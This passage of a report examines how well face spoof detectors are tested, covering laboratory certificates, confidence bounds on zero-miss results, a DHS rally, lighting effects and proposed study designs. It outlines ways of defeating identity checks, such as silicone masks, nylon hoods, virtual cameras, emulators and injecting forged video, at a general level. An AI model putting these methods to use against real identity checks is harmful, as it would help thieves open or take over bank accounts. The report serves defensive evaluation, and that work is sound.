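| FLIP | 9.07% | 5.89% | 15.67% | 10.41% |
| LMFD | 12.57% | 9.19% | 12.51% | 16.52% |
| GACD | 17.41% | 28.40% | 20.00% | 32.62% |

CF had never trained on nylon, yet it could stop 95% of the hoods worn on a face while flagging about 2% of genuine pictures. Manasa and colleagues think that stretched fabric blurs the printed face and removes fine texture in much the same way each time. A detector that had learned to detect blur and missing texture in paper prints could recognise them in nylon too.

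But the researchers set each threshold using the scores of the nylon attacks themselves. A bank that has never seen a nylon hood would have to use a threshold from other data, and the smart-glasses experiment illustrates how much the error rates can then change.

Results also depended heavily on the choice of training data. When mannequins wore the hoods, CF flagged an average of 29.49% of genuine pictures at a 5% miss rate, with a standard deviation of 40.70 percentage points across its four versions. A spread that large means at least one version flagged more than half of the genuine pictures. A bank that bought that version could not have predicted this from the average equal error rate of 6.66%.

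Other differences between the two groups of pictures may have made the task easier. Everyone who showed their own face was Asian, while the hoods also depicted African and Caucasian faces. All but two of the hoods depicted men. The study did not run a matcher, so it's unknown how many hoods a bank would have accepted as the person in the photograph.

### Low false alarms on an unseen instrument

None of these studies shows a detector reliably catching a new kind of instrument at a low false alarm rate with a threshold fixed in advance. The smart-glasses study used a fixed threshold but tested on another silicone imitation mask, while the nylon study tested a new instrument but set the threshold using the test data. DINOFAS comes close in a test on OULU-NPU that changes the room, the phone, and the printer or screen together. It missed 5% of attacks and flagged 0.83% of genuine presentations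 as attacks, but the attacks were still prints and replays.

A convincing evaluation would combine what these tests did separately. The developer would hand over a finished detector, and a bank would set the detector's threshold so that 1% of honest customers at its own cameras trigger a false alarm. Someone else would then choose attack instruments unlike any in the training data and report the miss rate for each one. NIST took a step towards this in 2023 by testing detectors on attack types it did not disclose, but outsiders can't tell whether developers had trained on something similar.

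As with silicone masks, the test would also need many examples of each instrument. If a detector caught all 28 nylon hoods, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10% at the 95% confidence level.

The number of instrument types tested matters too. If a detector passed this test on 14 types it was not trained on, then by the same calculation up to 19% of other types could still defeat it, even if the 14 were a random sample of everything an attacker might use. Attackers don't choose at random, so the chance that their next instrument works could be higher.

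## Do laboratory tests predict security in use?

Few banks can commission silicone masks to test a spoof detector, so they usually ask the vendor for a laboratory certificate. A certificate is good evidence that the product stops the attacks the laboratory tried, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform in use. In a recent US government test, 14 of 18 detectors missed more attacks than the government's limit allowed.

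### What a certificate covers

In August 2026 the American laboratory iBeta spent about a week attacking Verigram's spoof detector, ID Liveness. According to iBeta's *Verigram PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026), for each instrument, testers alternated three attacks with one genuine presentation until they had made 150 attacks or eight hours had passed. The software accepted none of the 900 attacks, a total that implies six instruments.

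The result applies to one version of the software, running in the Safari browser on an iPhone 15, so a bank whose customers use Android phones would need another test. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, lists the products it has evaluated in its *Attestation Letters*, which gives the version tested and marks two letters from 2022 as superseded by a 2025 evaluation. Some vendors request retests themselves, as Suprema did to confirm that its product still conformed (iBeta, *Suprema PAD Level 1 Retest Confirmation Letter*, 2026).

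If part of the detector runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change it without the bank installing anything. iBeta's *Nubarium PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) gives a version number for the model on the server, but iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) mentions only "backend cloud components". The letters for Verigram, Nubarium and Incode don't give the detector's threshold. A bank that loosens the threshold after customers complain is no longer running the system that iBeta tested.

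ISO/IEC warns in its testing standard, 30107-3, that error rates for one set of spoofing instruments may not apply to another, and that a second laboratory may not be able to reproduce those rates. A tester who learns how best to hold or light an instrument may also succeed more often with it.

### Levels 1 to 3

Laboratories group attacks into levels by the money, time and skill they require. The table lists iBeta's levels and, for each, a product that stopped every test attack in 2026.

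| Level | Attack methods | Time limit per instrument | Product | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and readily available | 8 hours | Verigram | 900 |
| 2 | Mid-level | 24 hours | Nubarium | 300, with five instruments |
| 3 | High-level | 56 hours | Incode | 900, with three instruments on two phones |

At Level 2, each type of instrument may cost up to $300, according to Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2*. That pays for some latex or resin masks, but not for the $4,000 silicone masks used in the earlier experiments on matchers. iBeta's staff describe Level 3 as including custom-made, hyper-realistic masks in *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article in Biometric Update. The testers also adjust the lighting to suit each attack and have more time to plan every attempt.

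The levels differ between laboratories. Biometric Update reported that BixeLab made 100 attacks in its Level 3 test of Oz Forensics, using four types of instrument that imitated five people. By comparison, iBeta made 900 attacks on Incode's software. Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field* reported in 2021 that a NIST auditor had let iBeta decide whether to offer a Level 3 test.

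Certificates also differ in which parts of a system they cover. iBeta tested only the spoof detectors of Verigram and Incode, but it tested Nubarium's detector and matcher together. It reported an attack match rate of 0% over 300 attacks on Nubarium's system. The matcher may have stopped some of those attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the detector works alone.

Incode's app showed the message "Face mask detected" for some of the attacks it stopped. If it shows the same message to people in medical masks, part of its perfect score may come from a rule that also locks out honest customers.

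### How much a score of zero proves

A detector that misses nothing in a test can still have a miss rate above zero. Suppose it misses a share *p* of attacks with one instrument, and each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing no misses in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, which gives

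*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Verigram's software stopped all 150 attacks with each instrument, but its true miss rate for any one instrument could still be as high as about 2%. This estimate uses the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate at about 3/n when none of n attacks succeeds. If the software stopped all 1,500 attacks in a larger test, the limit would fall to 0.2%.

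A large number of test attacks is less reassuring when it combines several instruments. iBeta's *Payface PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2024) reports 1,500 attacks without a miss, 150 with each of five instruments on each of two phones. If the detector always stopped four of the instruments but missed 0.9% of attacks with the fifth, it would still have about a 7% chance (0.991^300) of stopping all 300 test attacks with the fifth. The test therefore can't rule out that miss rate with 95% confidence. The average miss rate across the five instruments would be 0.18%, but a thief who used the fifth would have a 0.9% chance of success per attempt.

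A total can combine attacks on different products. Biometric Update's *Dermalog catches every spoof in Fime PAD tests for face, fingerprint biometrics* reports 1,500 attacks and no misses, but the laboratory, Fime, divided the attacks between face recognition software and a fingerprint scanner.

Attempts are rarely independent either. iBeta's testers tried each of five instruments ten times for each of the six people enrolled in Nubarium's system. If the 60 attempts per instrument were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 5%. But if a mask that fails once would fail every time, ten attempts with it provide no more information than one. Each instrument then had only six independent trials, and the exact formula gives a bound of 39%. The right figure probably lies between the two.

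Retries weaken the evidence further. A detector that misses 1% of attacks with one instrument has about a 22% chance of stopping 150 in a row. If the vendor could repeat the test once without changing the product, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about 39%. iBeta allows two retries after a failed readiness review and one during testing. A sensible vendor would fix the weakness before trying again. The letters for Verigram, Nubarium and Incode don't show whether there were earlier failures.

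These bounds don't apply to instruments that the laboratory didn't test. Even a million failed attacks with paper prints would not put an upper bound on the success rate of attacks with a nylon hood.

### The government's Remote Identity Validation Rally

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 18 spoof detectors in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. A bank, for example, validates identity remotely when someone opens an account from home with a selfie and a photograph of an identity document. According to Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part, the test involved 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A attacks used prints and screen replays, class B used imitation masks and cut-out photographs, and class C required special equipment or more money.

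Twelve of the detectors were passive, which meant that they judged images collected beforehand. For the six active ones, the testers ran the whole process of taking the picture with live users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives the number that met the government's limits:

| Requirement | Passive detectors, out of 12 | Active detectors, out of 6 |
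|---|---|---|
| Limit on missed attacks | 1 | 3 |
| Limit on false alarms | 8 | 2 |
| All limits | 1 | 1 |

DHS used code names, but several vendors have identified their entries. Paravision's, the only successful passive detector, missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Paravision says the next-best passive detector missed eight times as many attacks, or about 14%.

The active detector that met every limit came from Idemia Public Security. It missed 3.3% of attacks, raised false alarms on 4.8% of genuine users and took an average of 23 seconds. An entry from Identy.io missed no attacks, but its false alarm rate was about 6%, just above the 5% limit. Another active detector had the worst results of the six in every category.

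The second-best passive detector missed 14% of attacks. A system using it would exceed NIST's 7% limit on the attack match rate if its matcher accepted more than half of those missed attacks. In the earlier experiments, accurate matchers accepted more than half of the prints and replays.

The active group's better results don't prove that challenges such as turning the head are effective. Identy.io states in its press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), that its detector requires no gestures. Active detectors may have done better partly because they control how the phone takes the picture, while passive detectors can only analyze the images they receive.

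### Comparing the rally with certificates

Identy.io had earlier passed iBeta's Level 1 and 2 laboratory tests with no missed attacks and no false alarms. In the rally it again missed no attacks, but it flagged 3.4% of genuine users on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones. The comparison is rough because the company may have changed its software between the iBeta tests and the rally.

Aware's results suggest that a detector can stop expensive attacks and still miss cheap ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the company's passive entry blocked every class C attack but missed more attacks overall than the limit allowed, so its misses must have been in classes A and B. A Level 3 certificate is therefore a poor substitute for a Level 1 test. Aware also passed a Level 3 evaluation by BixeLab, according to Biometric Update's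 *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*, but possibly with a different version of its software.

Most entrants failed the rally, while vendors advertise zeros from laboratory tests. This contrast doesn't show that certificates are worthless, because vendors have little reason to publicise a failed laboratory test, whereas DHS published the failures too. Whether certificates mislead buyers depends on how many of the 14 detectors that missed too many attacks held a certificate for the same version. If most did, the laboratories' tests are too easy, but if few did, buyers can use certificates to avoid the weakest products.

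### Dim rooms and unsupervised selfies

The rally was closer to real use than a test on stored pictures, but its volunteers knew they were in a test. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) distinguish scenario tests, which simulate real use, from operational tests, which take place where people actually use the system. Their DHS-funded scenario test used pictures from September 2024 to measure how lighting and unsupervised selfies affect false alarms, but it did not measure missed attacks.

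The team photographed 634 paid volunteers with three models of phone and ran nine commercial passive detectors on the pictures. The vendors had set their detectors to flag 1% of genuine faces. Staff guided the volunteers in office light and in dim light. In a third condition, also well lit, the volunteers followed on-screen instructions and an app took the picture automatically. The table gives the false alarm rates of five of the nine detectors, each on the phone where that detector did worst.

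| Detector | Office light | Automatic capture | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Detectors below 3%, out of nine | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Detector C would have looked perfect in a well-lit laboratory. In dim light it flagged 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14 but only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22, so a laboratory that tested only the Samsung could have missed the problem even in dim light. Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results. It predicts that a typical detector with a false alarm rate of 1.4% in office light would have a rate of 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light.

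False alarms can also weaken security, because a bank may loosen the detector to avoid annoying honest customers, who account for most logins. In the earlier camera example, the made-up detector's scores average 0.30 for genuine faces and 0.70 for attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.52 flags 1.4% of customers and misses 3.6% of attacks. If customers in dim rooms score 0.36 on average, the detector flags 5.5% of them. Moving the threshold to 0.58 brings this back to 1.4%, but raises the miss rate for attacks in good light from 3.6% to 11.5%. The certificate still shows 0% because the software has not changed.

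### Attacks that avoid the camera

Even a perfect result in all these tests would be no evidence that a system can resist injection attacks. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, lists several ways to carry one out. An attacker can replace the phone's camera feed with a virtual camera, run the bank's app on an emulator (software that imitates a phone), alter the app's code while it runs, or send forged pictures directly to the vendor's servers. Haider works for a company that sells identity checks, but the methods he lists don't depend on its products.

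The ISO/IEC testing standard covers only attacks in front of the camera, so a detector can pass by recognising paper, screens and silicone without checking where the image came from. A video of the customer injected in place of the camera feed may contain none of those materials, so the detector could miss it.

Injection is also easier to repeat. A thief with an imitation mask has to put it on and face a phone for every attempt, while software can submit thousands of forged videos. If only one in 1,000 succeeded, 10,000 submissions would still open about ten accounts.

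In late 2024, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification that gives laboratories a common framework for testing defences against injection attacks. It does not cover presentation attacks, which fall under the ISO/IEC standard. A system can pass one kind of test and fail the other, so a bank needs results from both.

Certification of injection defences is still less demanding. In 2024, the FIDO Alliance added a programme for remote face verification to its requirements. According to Haider, those requirements address injection but do not require an independent laboratory to attempt an injection attack. Some vendors have paid for such a test anyway. BixeLab tested FaceTec's injection defences in 2025 and also evaluated the company's spoof detector at Level 3 that year.

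Injection tests have limits like those of spoofing tests. A system that recognises virtual cameras may still accept pictures sent straight to its server, and protection on one platform may not extend to another. Haider points out that an installed app can usually check more about a phone than a web page can. This matters for products like Verigram's, which iBeta tested in a browser.

### What certifiers can reply

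Laboratories make fairly modest claims about what their tests prove. iBeta's *Biometric Spoofing/PAD Testing* promises buyers "an indication" of how susceptible a system is to spoofing. BixeLab tells buyers to interpret a result in light of the instruments, method and version tested. Certifiers can reasonably argue that a bank has to buy some system, and that a limited test is better than relying on the vendor's own claims.

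The best argument for certificates is that they can remove products that fail against cheap attacks. In an earlier DHS test, from 2024, two active and two passive detectors stopped every attack, and the median detector missed 2% of screens and prints. But one detector missed 88% of screens and prints, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. That detector would almost certainly fail a Level 1 test, so a bank that required a certificate would avoid it. Thieves would then need more expensive instruments, and a $4,000 mask that imitates one customer isn't worth buying if the average account holds $1,000.

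The tests also seem hard enough that some products fail them. In Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*, an iBeta manager said that several companies had been trying to pass Level 3 when Yoti became the first to succeed. This is the laboratory's own account, but it is consistent with iBeta's practice of allowing retries.

Certifiers have weaker support for their claim that certificates make products comparable. A common method helps a bank compare two products tested by the same laboratory, but it can't rank them if neither missed an attack. The bank would then want to compare false alarms, which iBeta reports in a final report instead of the public letter. Comparing products tested by different laboratories is harder still. BixeLab tested Oz Forensics with 100 attacks, and iBeta tested Incode with 900. Both products received Level 3 certificates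 with no missed attacks, but by the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of missed attacks is 3% for Oz Forensics and 0.33% for Incode.

### What would count as evidence from the field

*Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of attacks on phones and defences against them, calls for standardised tests outside controlled conditions. Banks already have some of the data, but their logs don't directly show what share of spoofs the detector misses. Suppose a bank has a million logins, of which 100 are spoofs, and its detector misses 2% of spoofs and flags 1% of genuine customers. Staff would have to review about 10,100 flagged logins to find the 98 spoofs among them. The other two spoofs would not be flagged, and even after a customer reports missing money the bank may not learn how the thief got in.

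Banks could estimate the miss rate if they kept footage from flagged logins and confirmed frauds and if investigators recorded the instrument used in each case. The rate for an instrument would be the number of successful attacks divided by all attacks found with it. This estimate would probably be too low, because investigators never discover some successful attacks. Even so, a laboratory could run a certified detector on the footage and check whether criminals use instruments that its tests left out.

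US banks already report suspected fraud to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Haider notes that FinCEN asks them to include a standard term in reports of suspected deepfakes so it can group the cases. Those reports could show whether such fraud is becoming more common. They can't show how often detectors fail unless banks also count the attempts they stopped and record whether the attacker held a screen up to the camera or injected video directly into the system.

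Planned attacks on a working system would give a clearer answer. A bank could open accounts for consenting volunteers and hire testers to attack those accounts at unannounced times, using the laboratory's instruments and some the laboratory didn't use. If the detector stopped the laboratory's instruments about as often as its certificate suggests, the test result would hold for those instruments in the working system. If it also stopped the others, the certificate would be a better guide to real attacks than the bank had reason to assume.

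A casino's records don't show when a disguise has worked, so planned attacks may be the only practical way to measure how often disguises succeed there. The casino would have to add volunteers to its watchlist, send them through the door in disguise and count how many the system recognised.

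## What research would answer the open questions

Sending disguised volunteers into a casino would measure how often disguises work there, but not explain why. A player in a scarf and a false beard has covered part of his face, is trying to deceive the camera and is using particular objects to do it. Researchers can separate the effects of these three factors only by recording the same people with and without each one. They would also have to score the matcher and the spoof detector together, let attackers adapt, and test far more people than most studies have. Parts of this programme already exist, several in research on voices and fingerprints.

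### The same people in every condition

Each volunteer would serve as an honest user, a person in disguise and the target of spoofs. The researchers would film:

- his bare face
- his face in a protective mask
- his face with glasses, a scarf, a wig and make-up, worn as on an ordinary day
- his face with the same objects, used to avoid being recognised
- his face with the same objects, used to look like another volunteer
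- prints, screen replays and a silicone imitation mask of his face, each with and without a real protective mask over the nose and mouth

| Compare | With | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bare face | Protective mask | Covering, without deceit |
| Objects worn as on an ordinary day | Same objects, used to evade | Intent |
| Objects used to evade | Same objects, used to impersonate | The attacker's aim |
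| The target in person | A print, replay or imitation mask of him | Instrument |
| A spoof without a protective mask | The same spoof with one | Covering, on a false face |

Face recognition software can't detect intent, so comparing people who wear objects such as masks to deceive with people who wear them for other reasons would measure differences in how they wear them. People trying to deceive will probably cover more of their faces, so researchers should record how much of the face each picture hides and compare pictures that hide similar amounts.

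Some answers need four recordings at once. Suppose a matcher gives these average scores:

| | No protective mask | Protective mask |
|---|---|---|
| Customer in person | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Print of the customer | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.82, the bank accepts the customer and rejects the print. The protective mask lowers the customer's score by 0.20, so the bank lowers its threshold for masked faces to 0.62. But the mask lowers the print's score by only 0.10, so the bank now accepts the print too. A study that filmed only masked customers, or only spoofs, would not reveal the problem.

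The camera, room and lighting must stay the same across conditions, and each volunteer should go through the conditions in random order. Yusuf, Adebayo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* that a cue that separates genuine faces from attacks within one dataset may come from how that dataset was recorded.

The dataset also needs enrolment pictures, taken on another day. Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2014), in *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks*, point out that spoof datasets typically lack them, so nobody can run a matcher on the same recordings. The spoofs should come from a third set of pictures. The researchers should use different volunteers for training, setting thresholds and testing.

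Existing collections cover parts of this design, but none includes both disguises and spoofs of the same people. CRMA has protective masks and spoofs of the same 47 people, but no disguises. The AR Face dataset of 1998 shows 126 people in sunglasses and scarves. According to Singh and colleagues, algorithms soon recognised almost 95% of its disguised faces because everyone wore the same few accessories. Later datasets used more varied pictures from the web. A 2019 competition used such pictures and also included plastic surgery and bridal make-up. The entries accepted fewer than 10% of genuine pairs when set to make no false matches.

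Spoof research also relies on old data. In 2026, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested language models on four spoof datasets from 2012 to 2017. Howard and colleagues consider public datasets of limited use for evaluating commercial products because vendors can train on them. The new recordings should therefore include a public part for development and a secret part for testing.

### Scoring the matcher and the detector as one system

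A bank's system should accept customers and reject both spoofs and strangers showing their own faces. Reporting a single error rate for strangers and spoofs together is misleading, as Chingovska and colleagues explain. With 100 people and ten recordings of each, comparing every recording with everyone else's enrolment gives 100 × 99 × 10 = 99,000 stranger comparisons, while one spoof per recording gives only 1,000 spoof comparisons. A system that rejected every stranger and accepted every spoof would have a combined error rate of just 1%.

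Their expected performance and spoofability framework (EPS) sets the balance openly instead. It first combines the two kinds of wrong acceptance:

*W* = *ω* · (attack match rate) + (1 − *ω*) · (false match rate)

The weight *ω* runs from 0 to 1 and can stand for the share of spoofs among all illegitimate attempts. A system that accepts 50% of spoofs and 0.01% of strangers has *W* = 0.01% if *ω* = 0, but about 5% if *ω* = 0.1. A second weight, *β*, sets how much wrong acceptances matter compared with rejected customers:

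*E* = *β* · *W* + (1 − *β*) · (share of customers rejected)

The researchers choose the threshold that brings the two terms of *E* closest to equal on one group of people, then measure *E* on another group. They repeat this for many values of *ω* and plot *E* against *ω*. The operators of a supervised airport gate, where spoofs are rare, would look at the low end of the curve, and a phone maker would look further along. Chingovska and colleagues used the method on four face matchers, with and without spoof detectors, and free code for it is available on PyPI as *antispoofing evaluation*.

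Researchers who study speaker verification, the recognition of people by their voices, go further and put a price on each error. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, calculate the average cost per attempt for a spoof detector and a matcher that must both accept. In simplified notation, it is

cost = *C*₁ · *π*₁ · *R* + *C*₂ · *π*₂ · *F* + *C*₃ · *π*₃ · *A*

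For the whole system, *R* is the share of customers rejected, *F* is the share of strangers accepted and *A* is the attack match rate. Each *C* is the cost of the corresponding error, and the *π* terms are the assumed shares of attempts by customers, strangers and spoofers, respectively. In Kinnunen and colleagues' hypothetical bank, rejecting a customer costs 1 and accepting a stranger or a spoof costs 10. Of the attempts that aren't spoofs, 99% come from customers and 1% from strangers.

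The same formula works for faces. Take a bank whose customers all wear protective masks and whose attackers play videos of bare-faced customers. It uses ArcFace, set to accept 1% of masked strangers, either alone or with one of the two Inception detectors that Fang and colleagues trained on masked faces. If 1% of attempts are spoofs, the system with the detector that had only its last layer retrained costs

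1 × 0.9801 × 0.102 + 10 × 0.0099 × 0.0093 + 10 × 0.01 × 0.534 = 0.154

If 5% are spoofs, it costs

1 × 0.9405 × 0.102 + 10 × 0.0095 × 0.0093 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.534 = 0.364

| System | Customers rejected | Replays accepted | Cost with 1% spoofs | Cost with 5% spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace alone | 3.4% | 98.7% | 0.133 | 0.527 |
| ArcFace and Inception, last layer retrained | 10.2% | 53.4% | 0.154 | 0.364 |
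| ArcFace and Inception, trained from scratch | 21.2% | 3.9% | 0.213 | 0.220 |

The ranking at 1% spoofs is the reverse of the ranking at 5%. The detector trained from scratch is the best choice at 5% but the worst at 1%, because it turns away so many customers that the bank would do better with no detector. The bank would even do slightly better to let everyone in, which would cost 10 × 0.0099 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.199. The detector with the retrained last layer costs least only when spoofs make up about 1.5% to 2.1% of attempts.

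Spoofs would probably make up far less than 1% of attempts at a real bank, but each successful one could cost the bank far more than wrongly rejecting ten customers. The formula multiplies the share of spoofs by the cost of each, so spoofs that make up 0.01% of attempts and cost 1,000 each matter as much as spoofs that make up 1% and cost 10. The share can also change, because thieves will go where attacks succeed, and removing the detector would attract more of them. Researchers should therefore publish costs for a range of shares, as EPS does.

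The tandem formula assumes that the detector and the matcher err independently. Kinnunen and colleagues made this assumption mainly for convenience, because it lets different teams measure the two parts on different data. The proposed dataset would make the assumption unnecessary, since both parts would judge the same recordings. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) offers a version of the formula that needs only one final score per attempt, so it also works for systems without a separate detector.

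Whichever measure researchers use, they should fix the thresholds in advance. Kinnunen and colleagues tested one of the best detectors of synthetic and converted voices, and scored the system's errors on a scale where 1 means the detector is no help. The score was 0.037 when they chose the detector's threshold with hindsight, but 0.326 when they chose it on separate development data. For a leading detector of replayed recordings, the score rose only from 0.0715 to 0.0718. They suggest that the replays were more alike, because a single simulation had produced them all.

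Competitions on voice spoofing already score whole systems. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports a detection cost of 0.196 for a single matcher and detector in the ASVspoof 5 challenge, against 0.076 for the leading entry, which combined 12 systems. Both figures use the threshold that proved best after the scores were known. The challenge assumes that 5% of attempts are spoofs, as does *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026). For fingerprints, *Improving fingerprint presentation attack detection* (2025) compares whole systems when none of the attempts are attacks and when 10% are, and finds that a spoof detector adds security but also makes the system reject more genuine users. *t-DCF* (2018), which introduced the tandem detection cost, suggested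 that tests of other biometrics might adopt it.

### Secret instruments and attackers who adapt

Developers shouldn't know in advance which instruments a test will use. In NIST's 2023 test, the pictures were secret, but Ngan and colleagues note that every instrument had been publicly described, so developers could have prepared for all of them. A new test should include some instruments that nobody has publicly described.

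Secret instruments also need replacing, because vendors learn from their results and details leak. A test body could keep 12 instruments and replace four each year. Results on the eight that remain would show whether detectors had improved, and results on the four new ones would show how well detectors handle unfamiliar attacks. The test body could then publish the retired instruments for training. Ibsen and colleagues have already released their T-shirt recordings as a public database, which helps developers but means the recordings can no longer serve as a secret test.

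Even if an instrument is secret, a tester who uses it the same way every time isn't testing against an attacker who adapts. Suppose a detector and matcher together accept five instruments at rates of 0%, 0%, 1%, 2% and 30%. The average is 6.6%, just below NIST's 7% ceiling. If attempts are independent, a thief who tries each instrument once has a 32% chance of getting in, while one who has discovered the best instrument and uses it five times has an 83% chance.

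A test with attackers who can adapt would directly measure the thief's chance of success. Each attacker might get two weeks, $500 for materials and five tries at each of 30 volunteers' accounts. He would learn only whether each try had worked, and could change anything before the next. Half the attackers would also get a copy of the app to practise on. The main result would be the share of accounts opened within five tries, and the difference between the two groups would show how much practice helps. At the casino, each attacker would get five visits and learn that a disguise had failed only when a guard stopped him.

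Stating the attackers' limits in advance also makes the test fair to developers. With unlimited time and money, somebody will probably defeat any system, so a result means little unless readers know how much of each the attackers had.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has run a programme along these lines called Odin. It was split into Thor, which built detectors, and Loki, which attacked them. Identity Week's *IARPA seeks info on biometric attack detection tech* reports that no team could join both. The plan was to detect known attacks in the first phase, detect unknown ones in the second, and reach error rates suitable for real use in the third. According to ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence services, independent testers would draw on thousands of volunteers and check that the systems still recognised people at least as well as existing technology.

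The final target of IARPA's programme was to detect 97% of attacks on average with 0.2% false alarms, and the agency's *Odin* (2021) states that the methods "met or exceeded research goals". The agency was judging its own programme, and a 97% average is possible even if one attack instrument often evades detection.

### How many people to test

By the rule of three, a laboratory needs about 300 independent attempts without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of attacks with one instrument. But repeated attempts with the likeness of one person aren't independent.

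Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which a study must enlarge its sample:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them, which is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if all of a person's attempts have the same result. With ten attempts per person and a correlation of 0.3, *D* = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the laboratory needs 300 × 3.7 = 1,110 attempts on 111 people.

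| Attempts per person | Design effect | Attempts needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 390 | 195 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 660 | 132 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1,110 | 111 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 4,710 | 95 |

Extra attempts soon stop reducing the number of people required, which cannot fall below 90 at a correlation of 0.3. That correlation is an assumption, and a pilot study should measure the real value for each instrument.

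A large dataset can hold less evidence than its size suggests when many of its videos show the same people. Biometric Update's *Unidata expands demographic diversity in biometric liveness dataset* describes a commercial collection of 53,870 videos of 50 people, or more than 1,000 each. If results for videos of the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the collection would provide about as much information as 166 independent videos. Only 30 of the people had silicone masks made of their faces, so the mask videos would be worth at most 100 independent attempts. Even a detector that caught the mask in every one of those videos could have a true miss rate of 3%.

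A test that allows no misses would also fail some good detectors. A detector that misses 0.1% of attacks has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of stopping all 300 independent attempts, so it would fail about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 independent attempts, the laboratory could allow four misses and still conclude that the miss rate is below 1%, and the same detector would pass more than 99% of the time.

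The analysis also has to account for repeated measurements from the same person. Howard and colleagues fitted a model of false alarms that lets error rates vary between detectors and between phones, but not between volunteers, although each volunteer used all three phones. A future study should add a term for the person. In the adaptive test, it should also add one for the attacker, because someone who finds a working method will use it on most of his 30 accounts. For the same reason, recruiting more attackers will give the researchers more information than opening more accounts.

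### Demographic groups

A detector with a low average error rate may still fail one group of people much more often than others. Unidata says that tests on its customers' systems found error rates of up to 5%, unevenly spread between groups. Unidata sells a product to address this problem, but independent researchers have also found such differences. Biometric Update reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University Africa narrowed an accuracy gap between African and East Asian subjects from 3.07 percentage points to 0.75, partly by setting a different threshold for each group. A bank could do the same only if it knew or guessed every customer's group.

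Differences in false alarm rates between racial groups are hard to measure when some groups are small. The NIST test had 15,131 genuine pictures of White subjects, 3,583 of Black subjects and 1,400 of Asian subjects. If a detector's underlying false alarm rate were 1% for every group, the margin of error would be about 0.16 percentage points for the White subjects and 0.5 for the Asian subjects, even if every picture showed a different person.

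To show a miss rate below 1% in each of four groups, a laboratory would need to test 111 people per group, or 444 in total, with ten attempts per person. It could also measure skin tone with an instrument, as Howard and colleagues did at the volunteers' temples, instead of relying only on broad racial labels.

### Consent, masks and secrecy

Volunteers can agree to all this, and some already have. The paid volunteers in the study by Howard and colleagues consented under a protocol that an ethics board oversaw. Unidata says it paid its participants, told them how it would use the recordings and let them withdraw.

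EU data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, and people who have consented to its use may withdraw at any time. But if 100 laboratories have copies of someone's face, the researchers can't be sure that all of them will delete it. A single test body that keeps the recordings and runs developers' software on its own computers can delete them itself. This also improves security by keeping the test secret, but outside researchers then can't examine the pictures behind a surprising result.

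Volunteers whose faces are copied in silicone masks run an additional risk, because a good copy might unlock their phones or bank accounts. The laboratory would have to lock the masks away and destroy each one when the study ends or the volunteer withdraws.

Silicone masks of 111 people would cost $444,000 at $4,000 each. Unidata makes its masks from plaster casts and paints the moles and wrinkles by hand. A thief usually can't take a cast of a victim's face, so tests with these masks may overstate the threat. Researchers should also make some masks from photographs alone to see how much worse a thief's copy is likely to be.

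The hardest decision is what to disclose when a secret instrument defeats every product. Publishing it would warn banks but also teach thieves, while keeping it secret would leave banks relying on detectors that don't work. The US government chose secrecy for Loki, the attacking side of its programme. The announcement *Odin* explains that Loki's call for proposals would be classified because weaknesses in government systems may themselves be classified. A civilian test body could instead tell the vendors first, publish the miss rates after a fixed period, and release the instructions for making the instrument only when it retires that instrument from the test. Banks would then know which products had failed before thieves knew how to exploit them, unless the thieves had already discovered the method.
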